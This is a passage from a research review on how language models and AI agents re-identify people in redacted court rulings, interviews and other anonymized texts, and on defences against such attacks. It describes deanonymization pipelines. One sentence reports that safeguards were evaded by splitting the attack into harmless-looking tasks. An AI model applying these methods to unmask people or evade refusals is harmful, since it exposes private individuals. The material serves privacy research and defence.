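These tests also make the attacker's task much easier than searching the whole population of Poland, because they supply a short list that always includes the right person.

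### The order of filling

Each guess becomes a clue for later gaps, so an early mistake can mislead the model and an early success can help it. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (October 2025), Charpentier and Lison tested whether the order of filling the gaps matters, using the same 127 court cases. They used Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and retrained the search model because standard ones rely heavily on names, which redaction removes. They kept two levels of background knowledge. The first consisted of general documents, again including articles written from the original rulings, and the second added all the original rulings.

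They compared four orders: from the first gap to the last, from the last to the first, at random, and from the gap the model finds easiest to the one it finds hardest. To rank gaps by difficulty, they had the model guess each one and computed an entropy score from the probabilities of the tokens in the guess:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token and k is the number of tokens. (The printed formula has pₖ inside every logarithm, evidently a misprint.) Suppose the model's guess for a town has two tokens, each with probability 0.9. With base-2 logarithms, the score is about 0.27. If its guess for a surname has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, the score is about 0.94, so the program fills in the town first.

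The score is only a rough guide to difficulty. As written, the formula gives a token with a probability of 0.05 a score of 0.22, lower than the 0.5 it gives a token with a probability of 0.5, so a very doubtful guess can move ahead of a moderately doubtful one. The program also computes the scores only once, at the start, because updating them after every answer would multiply the work by (n + 1)/2 for a document with n gaps, or by 20 for a document with 39 gaps.

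### Voting across orders

An attacker doesn't have to choose one order. The program can fill the whole document several times in different orders and combine the guesses for each gap by a weighted vote:

A(c) = the sum of pᵢ over every run i that gave the answer c

The weight pᵢ is the probability the model gave its answer in run i. The weights are added up for each answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. Suppose three runs fill the gap in "the German city of [MASK]". The first gives Aachen with a probability of 0.40, the second Cologne with 0.60 and the third Aachen with 0.35. Aachen wins by 0.75 to 0.60, although Cologne had the highest probability in a single run. Voting helps when mistakes differ from run to run and right answers recur, but it can't correct a wrong name that every run copies from the same passage.

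Charpentier and Lison ran these tests with a standard version of Qwen3 and a reasoning version, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The table gives exact-match percentages for all masked passages.

| Order | General documents, standard | General documents, reasoning | With originals, standard | With originals, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to last | 10.5 | 12.9 | 44.7 | 51.3 |
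| Last to first | 11.4 | 13.2 | 36.8 | 53.9 |
| Random | 11.5 | 14.1 | 37.1 | 53.7 |
| Easiest first | 12.1 | 14.5 | 42.8 | 55.0 |
| Vote across all orders | 14.5 | 15.3 | 48.7 | 57.2 |

Charpentier and Lison call the effect of order negligible. This fits the results with general documents, where the best and worst orders are less than two points apart. With the originals available, however, the standard model restored 8 points more when it worked from first to last than from last to first. Some of that difference may be chance, since the reasoning model showed no such advantage and each figure comes from a single run. Filling the easiest gaps first was the best or second-best single order in every column. Voting beat all the single orders in every column, by between 0.8 and 4 points.

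### Knowledge and reasoning

In the voting results, the reasoning model's advantage over the standard model depended on which documents the attacker could search. When the collection included the originals, the reasoning model scored 57.2 percent and the standard model 48.7 percent. With general documents, the scores were 15.3 and 14.5 percent. Using the originals instead of general documents raised the standard model's score by about 34 points.

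The comparison slightly understates the benefit of reasoning, because the standard model's vote also included ten random orders, which Charpentier and Lison apparently did not run with the slower reasoning model. In single runs, reasoning added about 2 points with general documents and 7 to 17 points with the originals. One pass over the court cases took the reasoning model about 50 hours of computing time, compared with 2 hours for the standard model.

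A likely explanation is that reasoning helps a model choose between passages. The model receives ten of them, often about similar cases, and has to work out which date or town belongs in the gap. Comparing them carefully helps if one contains the answer. If none does, the model can rule out some possibilities but usually can't work out a surname or a case number. The results for direct identifiers fit this explanation. With general documents, the vote restored 6.9 percent of these identifiers without reasoning and 6.6 percent with it. With the originals, reasoning raised the figure from 77 to 82 percent.

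For a publisher, the risk that a masked passage will be restored therefore depends heavily on what else is available about the case. That risk can grow after publication if someone releases a related document.

It is unclear how far these results apply to today's strongest models. A model with 4 billion parameters stores far fewer facts than a frontier model, which may be able to supply some of the background without retrieving it. Charpentier and Lison tested only this model size and expect that the gains from reasoning and voting might shrink in larger models.

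### Later tests

Later studies have used larger models or richer records, but they measure somewhat different things. In *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026), Oh, Kim and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 masked versions of 144 court cases from the Text Anonymization Benchmark, with no background documents. Software had masked 94 percent of the identifying tokens, but this protected only 33 percent of the personal facts that the researchers had listed, and the model could infer the rest.

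This looks far worse than the results of Charpentier and Lison, but the task was easier. The model had to infer facts such as sex, nationality and occupation, not reproduce the removed words. A pronoun is enough to reveal someone's sex. The model also got half credit for a less precise answer, such as California for Los Angeles. The facts concerned everyone in the judgment, including people the masking was not designed to protect, but the result was only slightly better for the applicant alone, with 38 percent protected. A document can therefore reveal a good deal about the people in it even when the removed words are hard to restore exactly.

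Private details remain hard to restore from a prompt alone. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that in a trial of 100 queries, a language model recovered 1.53 percent of the values hidden behind placeholders and none of those replaced with invented substitutes. The 1.53 percent is close to the 1 percent that Charpentier and Lison found on court cases without background documents.

The strongest evidence that background knowledge matters comes from a test in which the attacker does not fill any gaps. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) matched redacted court cases from the same benchmark to a database of 1,268 records, one for each case, using a simple comparison of the words in the two texts. The program ranked the right record first 0.3 percent of the time when the records contained only basic metadata, 87 percent with keywords from the case, and 96 percent with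 the case text. When the program instead searched with clues that a language model had picked out of the redacted document, the success rate with keywords fell to 62 percent. A short list of clues leaves out many of the ordinary words that link a document to its record.

All of these attackers started with a ready-made collection. The agents in *AgentDoxx* (2026) instead search the web for background material themselves.

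## Inference or memory: how far the recovery rates can be trusted

A model that restores a missing name may have inferred it from the surrounding words or remembered it from training. If it inferred the name, similar redacted documents are probably at risk too. Researchers call the second possibility contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the unredacted original or a text close to it. In that case, the model's success is weak evidence that it could recover names from documents that were never public.

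Ochs and Habernal argue that the success rates of published attacks on redacted text are inflated because the attacks do not rule out contamination and other leaks. They do not conclude that redaction is safe, since it comes with no mathematical guarantee and they find it plausible that current reasoning models can infer removed details from the remaining text. But they argue that the published experiments don't show this, because the attacker already had the answer in some form.

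### Celebrities the model already knew

Kleinberg, Davies and Mozes (2022), in *Textwash*, paid people to write short descriptions of celebrities and then masked them with software of the same name. Patsakis and Lykousas (2023), in *Man vs the machine in the struggle for effective text anonymisation*, gave GPT-3.5 1,080 of these masked texts about 20 celebrities and asked who each one described. The model was right 72.6 percent of the time, or 79.7 percent with a second guess. Human readers had been right 26.4 percent of the time.

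Ochs and Habernal give the success rate as 59 percent, but that figure comes from a follow-up test. Patsakis and Lykousas took the 784 texts the model had got right, asked it which words in the originals were identifying, and removed those words instead of the ones Textwash had chosen. The model still identified the celebrity in 459 of them.

GPT-3.5 could draw on memory in this experiment because Adele and David Beckham are famous and appeared many times in its training data. Ochs and Habernal show that a few keywords are enough to make ChatGPT produce the missing details about Emma Watson. Kleinberg and colleagues asked participants to write their own descriptions, because a search engine could have traced real Wikipedia sentences to their source. The model therefore had to recognize facts about a person rather than familiar sentences. Ochs and Habernal mistakenly describe the texts as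 rewritten Wikipedia biographies, which would have let the model draw on memory more directly.

Fame made people easier to identify in an earlier test with human readers, who named 18 percent of the very famous people, 2 percent of people who had a Wikipedia page but were not widely known, and 1 percent of invented people. Since nobody can recognize an invented person, the 1 percent probably comes from names the software had missed. Patsakis and Lykousas did not try their model on the lesser-known group, which would have been a better guide to the risk for ordinary people.

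Poor redaction, as well as fame, made people identifiable. Every reader identified Ed Sheeran from one description in which the software had left in mentions of his ginger hair, Taylor Swift's surname and the title "Shape of You". Better redaction would have removed these clues, so such identifications are evidence against the software.

### One masked text, two right answers

Ochs and Habernal use one of the celebrity descriptions to show another problem with scoring. The software had masked an actress's name, age, birthplace, best-known role and film series, but left the statement that she was an activist and an outspoken feminist. GPT-4 filled the gaps with Emma Watson, Paris, Hermione Granger and *Harry Potter*, which matched the original. Angelina Jolie, Los Angeles and Lara Croft would also have fitted the unmasked text.

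If the description had been about Jolie, the software would have produced the same masked text. The model would presumably have answered "Emma Watson" again, and the redaction would have counted as a success. The score therefore depends on who is in the test set. Suppose a masked description fits ten people and the model always names the most famous one. It will be right every time if the test set contains only that person, and one time in ten if it contains all ten equally often.

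The example may exaggerate the ambiguity, since Ochs and Habernal shortened the description and the omitted sentences might rule Jolie out. But gaps within a text can also have several true answers. *Man vs the machine* (Patsakis and Lykousas, 2023), an earlier version of their paper, reports that the model correctly filled 20 of 23 gaps in one description. In two of its three misses, the model answered Burberry and Lancôme where the original named Vogue and Chanel, but the woman had advertised products for all four companies. Exact match rightly counts these answers as misses because they don't recover the removed words, even though they are true of the woman.

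### News articles about Swiss defendants

Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, tested whether language models could restore people's names that the Swiss Federal Supreme Court had masked in its published rulings. They identified the people in seven rulings by hand, matching details such as the file number or the length of a prison sentence to newspaper reports. They then collected about 100 articles on each case, partly by searching for the person's name, and mixed in 1,000 unrelated articles. A search program picked the five most relevant passages for each ruling and passed them to GPT-4, which identified five of the seven people, one of them by full name. Without the articles, none of the models they tried identified anyone.

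Ochs and Habernal object that the newspapers had already published the names, so masking the rulings could not keep them private. The setup also made the attack easier, because the researchers chose only cases that a person had already solved and used the answers to build the collection. Five out of seven is therefore evidence that a model can connect a ruling with press coverage, but it can't be used to estimate how many Swiss defendants are at risk.

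Nyffenegger and colleagues also ran a much larger test, on 7,673 rulings from 2019. Only the court knew the names, so it checked the plausible guesses. Two models trained on Swiss legal text identified one person, and the researchers conclude that the risk is minimal in the vast majority of cases. This is some of the best evidence in favour of redaction, but it is weaker than it looks because the successful models had only 561 million parameters and the researchers tested GPT-4 on just 50 of the rulings. GPT-4 kept replying that the person was not in the text, which may reflect a tendency to withhold names as much as an inability to identify people.

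Another of their experiments helps separate memory of exact wording from knowledge of facts. They masked the names in 10,000 Wikipedia biographies and also made paraphrased versions. GPT-4 gave at least part of the right name for 71 percent of the people. For five other models, the average fell only from 35 percent on the original wording to 33 percent on the paraphrases when both versions had the same number of characters. When both had eight sentences, it fell from 33 to 28 percent, but the paraphrased sentences were about a third shorter and so contained less information. The models had evidently learned about the people, as Ochs and Habernal would expect, but recognition did not depend much on the exact words. Rewording a text about a well-known person is therefore unlikely to hide who it is about.

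### Models trained on the unredacted texts

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, further trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare facilities, with the names left in. Ochs and Habernal report that when the researchers later masked the names, the models restored up to 18 percent of them in the court cases and 15 percent in the emails. Models trained on the redacted texts restored none.

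That comparison is the clearest evidence for the memory explanation, because only one set of models had seen the names. The zero may be slightly misleading, since a model trained on masked text learns to write a mask where a name belongs. Still, the 18 percent measures what the models remembered and is not evidence that the names could be inferred from the surrounding words.

Lukas and colleagues wanted to know what outsiders could extract from a model that a company had trained on private data, such as one that suggests the next words of an email. Training on the originals is therefore part of what they were studying. The result misleads only when someone cites it as evidence about redacted documents in general.

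### Recognition with 95 percent of the words masked

In *Unsupervised Text Deidentification* (2022), Morris, Chiu and colleagues trained models to match masked Wikipedia biographies with 728,321 profiles taken from the fact boxes beside the articles. When they masked every word that also appeared in a person's profile, the models still picked the right profile 32 percent of the time. The paper also gives individual examples in which the models succeeded with at least 95 percent of the words masked.

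Ochs and Habernal think the models had very probably memorized the sentence structure of these biographies. They note that the underlying language models had trained on Wikipedia, and add that Morris and colleagues then trained them further on the biographies. The claim about further training is wrong for the test biographies, which Morris and colleagues left out of it.

Morris and colleagues consider memorization unlikely, partly because the models identified nobody before the further training, but this is a weak argument. The models had not yet learned to match biographies with profiles, so they would have scored close to zero whatever they remembered. A better explanation is that the masking left the punctuation in place and showed how many words each gap contained. For example, knowing that a masked hockey team has a three-word name narrows the National Hockey League's 32 teams to 11.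 Wikipedia biographies also follow similar patterns within each profession, which makes such clues more useful than they would be in a letter or a witness statement.

Memory and layout may both have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The experiment also gave the attacker a profile of every target. The 95 percent examples show that a model can match a heavily masked text to a record it already has, but a model without those records would have to produce the name itself.

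The objection about memorized originals also applies to Charpentier and Lison's attacks on court cases and biographies, as they acknowledge.

### A test on little-known texts

Ochs and Habernal ran their own attack on texts that were unlikely to be in the model's training data. They used gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model that OpenAI released for download on August 5, 2025. Their first collection contained transcripts of 41 travel videos uploaded to YouTube after that date. Each video had fewer than 100 views, which made it less likely that the training data included transcripts of earlier videos from the same channel.

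The second collection consisted of 28 Czech court notices from October 2018. Czech courts remove the links to such notices within 30 days, but these files had stayed online, and Ochs and Habernal found them by chance during another project. They machine-translated the notices into English.

Presidio's pattern rules and a separate name-recognition model masked both collections. gpt-oss-120b was prompted to list the clues in each document and then give three guesses for every gap. A gap counted as restored if any of the three guesses exactly matched the original text.

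| Type of detail | Gaps in videos | Restored (%) | Gaps in notices | Restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 747 | 19.4 | 294 | 11.9 |
| Organizations | 151 | 13.9 | 190 | 3.7 |
| People's names | 110 | 15.5 | 243 | 0.8 |
| Nationalities, religions and political groups | 102 | 29.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dates and times | 4 | 25.0 | 23 | 0 |
| Web addresses, phone numbers, emails and other numbers | 6 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
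| All | 1,120 | 19.1 | 805 | 5.5 |

The results varied widely between documents. The model restored about half the gaps in one video and 36 percent in one notice, but none in 10 of the videos and 11 of the notices.

Places account for about two-thirds of the hits in the videos and four-fifths of those in the notices. Many of the places were famous. In one family's video, the software had masked "New York" and "Times Square" but left mentions of the "I Love NY" gift shop, giant billboards and crowds. The model worked out both places. One missed mention can reveal several other masked words, since a city suggests its landmarks and the country suggests people's nationalities.

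Most of the names the model recovered from the videos belonged to public or religious figures, such as Buddha and Murasaki Shikibu, who wrote *The Tale of Genji*. It never recovered the names video makers gave when introducing themselves. The 0.8 percent recovered from the Czech notices is about two of 243 names. Ochs and Habernal trace these successes to a sentence that appeared three times in one document. The software had masked the name in two places and missed it in the third, so the model could copy it.

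When the context gave no clue, the model guessed common Czech names such as Jan Novák. None of these guesses was right, but Ochs and Habernal point out that such guessing would make a real Jan Novák appear to be at greater risk than someone with a rare name, even though a lucky guess at such a common name hardly identifies anyone.

The breakdown is more reassuring for private people than the overall rates, which Ochs and Habernal call alarming. There is no sign that the model inferred a private person's name from context alone. The main failures were in detection, and a human reviewer could have caught many of them. The test is also limited because it used only one prompt, the translation may have hidden some clues, and general knowledge of New York still helped the model with a video it had never seen.

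Exact match was again too strict in places. For one gap where the transcript had "New York", the test counted "New York City" and "NYC" as wrong. Some measurement errors therefore understate the danger.

### When recall does harm

A real attacker has no reason to avoid contamination, and will use a news story about a defendant if the model remembers it or can search for it. Ochs and Habernal reply that redaction cannot protect information that is already public. That is a good reason not to blame the software, but it doesn't help the defendant. A court needs to know before it publishes if masking cannot protect people whose cases were in the newspapers.

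The disagreement is partly about what counts as a breach of privacy. A newspaper article that names Joan Pettifer as the only vet in Skelby reveals no secret. The redacted report adds that the vet warned twice about the leak at the works. Once someone connects the two, Pettifer's employer or neighbours know that she gave the warnings. The model recalled only public facts, but they tie her to testimony that had not been publicly linked to her.

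Such links can harm people. Nyffenegger and colleagues cite at least 18 requests for name changes in Switzerland over a decade, made after people had identified convicts, and blame careless media coverage. They also illustrate how several articles may each mention a different detail, so that only a reader who combines them can identify the person. A language model makes combining such details easier, even if it discovers no new facts.

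A model can also memorize an organization's private records. Patsakis and Lykousas describe a company that trains a model on its own customer records and then receives anonymized records from another company with some of the same customers. The model may have memorized details about those shared customers, much as GPT-3.5 has about celebrities. The celebrity test roughly approximates this case, and the results of Lukas and colleagues suggest that training on private records can help a model restore names. Neither experiment tested the two-company case directly, and a customer who appears in only a few records is much harder for a model to memorize than a celebrity.

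Recall does little additional harm when the masked text contains nothing new. A participant's description of Adele consists of public facts, so naming her reveals no secret. The same is true when a model restores a name in a judgment whose unredacted version is freely available from the court. These tests can show that a model is able to recover names, but a privacy breach requires a text that contains something outsiders did not know about the person.

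By that standard, the studies still support the claims that redaction often fails to hide well-known people and that a model can connect a masked text with news reports or records. They do not show that a model working from a redacted document alone can usually name a private person. They also do not show that redaction is safe for private people, because only a few attacks used genuinely obscure texts, and those relied on weak models or a single prompt.

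### Evidence from private records

Ochs and Habernal argue that only tests on private text can establish whether a model inferred the redacted text or remembered it, because public text may be in the training data. Text written by a language model is no substitute, because that model may reproduce real details from its training data or choose the same common names that the attacking model guesses. Artificial text may also lack the small clues found in real documents, which would make redaction look safer than it is.

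Ochs and Habernal asked their university's ethics board for permission to redact leaked private documents and try to recover the hidden text. The board refused, because the people concerned had not consented and a successful method could expose others whose redacted records were already public. It suggested using artificial text instead. Ochs and Habernal conclude that public researchers currently cannot run a convincing test that others can check and repeat.

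*DIRI* (Morris, Campion and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack on real notes about heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. Because the notes were private, the language model almost certainly had not seen them in its original training. After the best masking tool had hidden over 20 percent of the text, the attack still matched 9 percent of the notes to the right patient in a database of several thousand. Random guessing would succeed less than 0.1 percent of the time. In one case, age, sex and city were enough to identify the patient, because nobody else in the database had the same combination.

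This result shows that a program can re-identify patients without having memorized the original notes, but it assumes a well-equipped attacker. The program had the patients' demographic records and tens of thousands of other masked notes to train on. The researchers also selected notes that contained many of the details in those records. Choosing notes this way and letting the program read more of each one raised its accuracy from 5 to 90 percent during development. The 9 percent is therefore closer to the risk from an insider or a thief with the hospital's database than to the risk from an outsider who has only a chatbot.

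None of these studies tested a strong current model on a large set of private documents that people had carefully redacted, without giving it a list of candidates. A hospital or court could run that test on its own computers and publish only the totals, much as the Swiss court checked guesses without releasing the names. It would need to test the same model alone, with web search, and then with the institution's records. Switching off web search, as some later tests do, is not enough by itself because the model can still draw on its memory. The results would also need to separate public figures from private people, and mentions the redactors missed from details the model inferred. A publisher can correct a missed mention but may have to remove much more of the text to prevent an inference.

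## Identifying the person behind an anonymized text

An attacker can work out who a redacted text is about without filling any of the gaps, because the remaining words may fit only one person. Singling out one of the world's 8 billion people takes about 33 bits of information, and a clue that fits one person in 1,000 provides about 10. Three such clues leave roughly eight people, and a fourth will usually leave one. Real clues overlap, so they rule out fewer people than this. For example, vets are more likely than most people to live near farms.

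### Attributes inferred from ordinary remarks

Writers give away many of these clues without stating them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether nine models could infer details such as age, income and location from the public comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 percent of the time. In one example, it identified a commuter's city as Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there. After a Microsoft tool masked the places it detected, GPT-4 still got about 55 percent of locations right, down from 86 percent.

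The researchers worked out the answers themselves by reading the profiles and kept only those they were fairly sure of. The scores therefore measure agreement with careful human readers, who may sometimes have been wrong.

### From a profile to a name

Identifying someone from an age, a job and a city requires comparing those details with real people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated that comparison in four stages, which they call extract, search, reason and calibrate. They describe the attack only in general terms, to make misuse harder.

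An attacker first has a language model read an account's posts and extract what they reveal about the writer, such as schools, jobs and hobbies. The attacker then converts this summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and searches a database for the 100 candidates with the closest embeddings. A cheap model picks the most likely of the 100 or rejects them all. A more capable model then compares the chosen candidate with the account in detail and rates its confidence in the match. The attacker discards every match below a chosen confidence score. A higher cut-off yields fewer matches, but a larger share of them are correct.

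Lermen and colleagues tried this on 987 LinkedIn users, looking for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology forum. With the cut-off set for 99 percent precision, the program found 45.1 percent of the accounts, or about 445, and made four or five wrong matches. An older method found 0.1 percent, or one person. Most of the gain came from the reasoning stage, since the search alone reached 4.4 percent.

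The older method adapts a 2008 attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings with public film reviews. It was not built to compare career histories, so the contrast is somewhat unfair. In a fairer test, both methods had to link Reddit users' posts in a general film forum with their posts in smaller ones. At 99 percent precision, the older method matched no users and the new one matched only 2.8 percent. The new method matched more users when they had mentioned more of the same films in both places. At 90 percent precision, it matched 3.1 percent of those who had mentioned one film in both and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

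Lermen and colleagues also tested a simpler attack that needed no prepared database. They gave an AI agent a description of a Hacker News user and let it search the web for the person's name. The agent correctly named 226 of 338 users, named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Its precision was therefore 90 percent. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. A skilled investigator could have followed the same clues but might have needed hours for each person.

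### Why these people were easier to find

Lermen and colleagues needed to know the right answers, so they chose Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, then removed the links, names and usernames before the test. But people who link to their real identity have little reason to watch what they write, and their posts probably contain more clues than those of someone trying to stay anonymous. The edited profiles also still mentioned employers, universities and even the names of people the user knew. The researchers acknowledge that all this may inflate the share of people found. They also suspect that the models had been trained on Hacker News, although scores rose when the models had more time to reason, which memory alone would not explain.

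The database test was also easy because every person in it had an account on the list. A real attacker often searches for someone who isn't there. Precision then depends on four quantities:

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who are on the list. Of those targets, T is the share whom the attack matches correctly, and W is the share it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of targets not on the list whom it matches to someone. Suppose T is 50 percent and both W and F are 1 percent. Then 98 percent of the matches are correct if every target is on the list, but only 33 percent are correct if one target in 100 is.

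Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their attack on Reddit histories would find about 9 percent of the matchable users at 90 percent precision. To achieve this, the attack could wrongly match only about one in a million of the targets who have no match. They estimated that error rate from about 5,000 such targets. That is far too few to distinguish one in a million from one in 10,000, so the experiment can't establish that the attack is this precise, though it may be.

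### The Anthropic interviews

On December 4, 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. Anthropic had redacted some details. The interviewer had asked the 125 scientists among the participants to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 transcripts in which scientists mentioned published work and had a model search the web for the publications. The model rated its confidence "very high" in seven cases. Li checked these by hand and accepted six. In the seventh, the paper was probably still under review, though the search had found earlier work by many of the same people. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li got past the models' safeguards by dividing the attack into tasks that each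 looked harmless.

Li found six scientists' publications, but a publication does not always identify the interviewee. Some were theses, which did identify the interviewee because a thesis has a single author. A paper with several authors only narrows the search to those authors.

Lermen and colleagues then ran their agent on 33 of the scientists, without disguising the task, and judged that it had identified nine. It named two people who did not fit the transcripts, and it refused or gave no name for the other 22. Neither study had a list of participants to check its matches against. Both also started with scientists who had discussed their research, so a success rate of about one in four does not apply to the interviews as a whole. *AgentDoxx* attacked all 1,250 transcripts, most of them from people who were not scientists, and confirmed 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. It counted a match only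 if the same name came up in at least three of four runs.

Being named could hurt these people. Some had criticized colleagues, doubted their own technical skills or described uses of AI that their employers might not allow. The interviewer's follow-up questions had also drawn out details that together made several projects recognizable.

Li told Anthropic about the attack the day after the release and suggested withdrawing the data and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". As of January 8, 2026, it had only clarified this in the notes that accompany the data. The participants' consent resolves part of the objection, but the interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that nothing they said would be "personally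 attributed" to them, which they could reasonably have taken as a promise of anonymity.

### A test with known answers

For *AgentDoxx*, published in October 2026, Jianing Wen and Li wanted a collection of interviews in which they knew every speaker's identity. They chose 822 people who had taken questions from the public on Reddit under their real identities and had linked to a web page about themselves. One language model collected facts about each person from those pages, and another wrote an invented interview in which the person talks about using AI at work, without names or other direct identifiers. Reviewers removed any identifiers that remained. Thirty human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones; 49.3 percent of their verdicts were correct.

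Wen and Li then told 15 model configurations to identify the speakers. A configuration is a model with particular settings, such as whether it can search the web and how much time it has to reason. Those with search could make up to ten searches per interview, and a filter removed results from the Reddit forum where the speakers had introduced themselves. The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0 to 48.3 percent of interviews. Two of the five used models that anyone can download, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

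These rates are many times higher than the 3.4 percent for the real interviews, and the design explains much of the difference. In the model-written interviews, every fact about the speaker came from a public web page, and the model had instructions to include as many of these facts as would sound natural. Real people talk about many things that aren't on any web page. The test on real interviews also used a weaker model and a stricter standard of proof. Wen and Li warn against reading their figures as the risk for the general population.

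The risk also differed by occupation. Averaged over the configurations, the models confidently and correctly named 51 percent of professors and 6 percent of actors. A professor's university, field and publications are public and together identify one person, while an actor shares each film credit with the rest of the cast.

### Whether search finds a name or confirms it

Three downloadable models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, identified 15 to 28 percent of the speakers without search. Their information about these people can only have come from training.

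To see what web search contributed, Wen and Li checked whether a model searched for the right name before or after it appeared in a search result. If the model searched for it before, it already had the name and used the web to confirm it. If the name appeared in a result first, the web had probably supplied it. Kimi K3 confirmed a name it already had in 22.4 percent of interviews and discovered one in 19.1 percent. The two Gemini models and the version of GPT-5.6 Terra with the most time to reason discovered names three to five times as often as they confirmed them.

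A rerun with search switched off supported this reading. Kimi K3 still identified 81 percent of the people whose names it had earlier confirmed, but only 25 percent of those whose names it had discovered. Removing someone's web pages from a search engine would therefore protect them from some models much more than from others.

Finding the right page was the hardest part. When the person's name appeared anywhere in the search results, the models identified them 91 percent of the time, but even the most successful configuration brought up the name in only 53 percent of interviews. The five best configurations were almost equally accurate, though their average search time per interview ranged from 41 to 258 seconds.

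### Masking, false details and instructions

Wen and Li tried several defences on 143 interviews for which at least one configuration had already named the right person. The table shows how often 12 configurations still did so with the defences in place.

| Defence | Characters changed (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Best configuration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.1 | 97.2 |
| Masking names, places and similar details | 0.42 | 62.0 | 85.3 |
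| Masking plus paraphrasing | 1.50 | 45.9 | 65.7 |
| Paraphrasing passages that a trained model flagged | 0.91 | 48.4 | 72.7 |
| Removing passages that a trained model flagged | 2.64 | 35.1 | 55.9 |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85 | 34.2 | 56.6 |
| Telling the attacking model to respect privacy | None | 21.6 | 58.0 |

After masking with Presidio, 85.3 percent of the sampled interviews were still identifiable by at least one configuration. The sample included only interviews known to be identifiable, not all 822. Kimi K3 alone also scored 85.3 percent, so either no other configuration solved an interview that Kimi missed or the combined figure is too low. Presidio changed fewer than one character in 200 because the identifying details were ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a span of years.

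The modest drop in average accuracy, from 75 to 62 percent, may also overstate the effect of masking. Wen and Li had picked interviews on which some models had already succeeded, and models search differently on each run, so a second attempt would probably have scored lower even on unchanged text.

False details worked better. Wen and Li had a model replace the true facts in each interview with plausible inventions of the same kind, and no configuration could then identify the speaker in 44 of the 143. At least one configuration still identified the speaker in the other 69 percent. Some facts appeared in several places and remained in one of them. Several reasoning models also detected that an invented detail contradicted the rest of the interview, treated it as a transcription error and kept their original identification. An interview full of false facts is also of limited use to a researcher.

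For another defence, Wen and Li trained a small model on records of earlier attacks, including what the attackers had searched for, to mark the passages that gave people away. Deleting these passages protected people about as well as inserting false details. But the records came largely from the same configurations that they used in the test, so the method might do less well against an unfamiliar attacker.

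An instruction not to identify anyone produced the lowest average identification rate, but its effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and one version of GPT-5.6 Terra stopped naming the right person, while Llama 4 Maverick went from 43 to 48 percent. A model may also withhold a name it has found. The person's name still came up in Gemini 3.1 Pro's searches for 62 percent of the interviews. Across all models, more than half of the answers that withheld a name still described the person's distinguishing details. One answer gave a research fellow's field, two institutions and unusual type of post, which is enough for anyone with a search engine to identify the person. A company that offers a model as a service can impose such an instruction, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave it out.

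### Recognition from writing alone

Wen and Li tested no models newer than July 2026 and none from Anthropic. Stronger models have come out since, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Iyyer, 2026) reports that such models can often name the author of a text without a search, a list of candidates or other writing to compare. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model can't have memorized them. It also gave the right username for 69 percent of comments by very active Reddit users.

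Models differ widely at this task. *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026), a Chinese press report, gives five models' scores on the reviews, ranging from 55.4 percent for Fable to 5.4 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. According to the report, Fable also identified who wrote 56 percent of 398 private reviews from other conferences. A review shows what its author knows and cares about as well as how they write, so the scores probably don't measure style alone.

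Whether a model can identify a writer depends largely on how much of their writing it saw in training. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 an unpublished 125-word passage and having it name Piper as the most likely author. A friend got the same answer on another computer. Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, quotes Piper's further finding that the AI could not identify friends who had published little under their own names. The facts in a statement are therefore much more likely than its style to reveal an obscure witness.

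A company that already holds samples of someone's writing may be able to identify that person's anonymous messages even if the person isn't famous. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examines services that hide a chatbot user's identity from the provider but let it read the messages. The researchers compared anonymous conversations with earlier ones from known users. They correctly linked at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent of users in a collection of programming sessions and about 10 percent in a collection of general chats. Their matching threshold was loose enough to accept one in ten false matches, so many links would need further checking. Tools that rewrite the messages made almost no difference.

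### Identification during ordinary work

A model may also identify someone when nobody has asked it to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of invented ten-record tables, one anonymous and one with customer or staff identifiers. Exactly one person appeared in both. The user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Depending on the kind of clue, Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70 to 80 percent of cases and GPT-5 in 0 to 25 percent. When the user asked for a match without naming anyone, the averages were 92 percent for Claude 4.5 and 85 percent for GPT-5.

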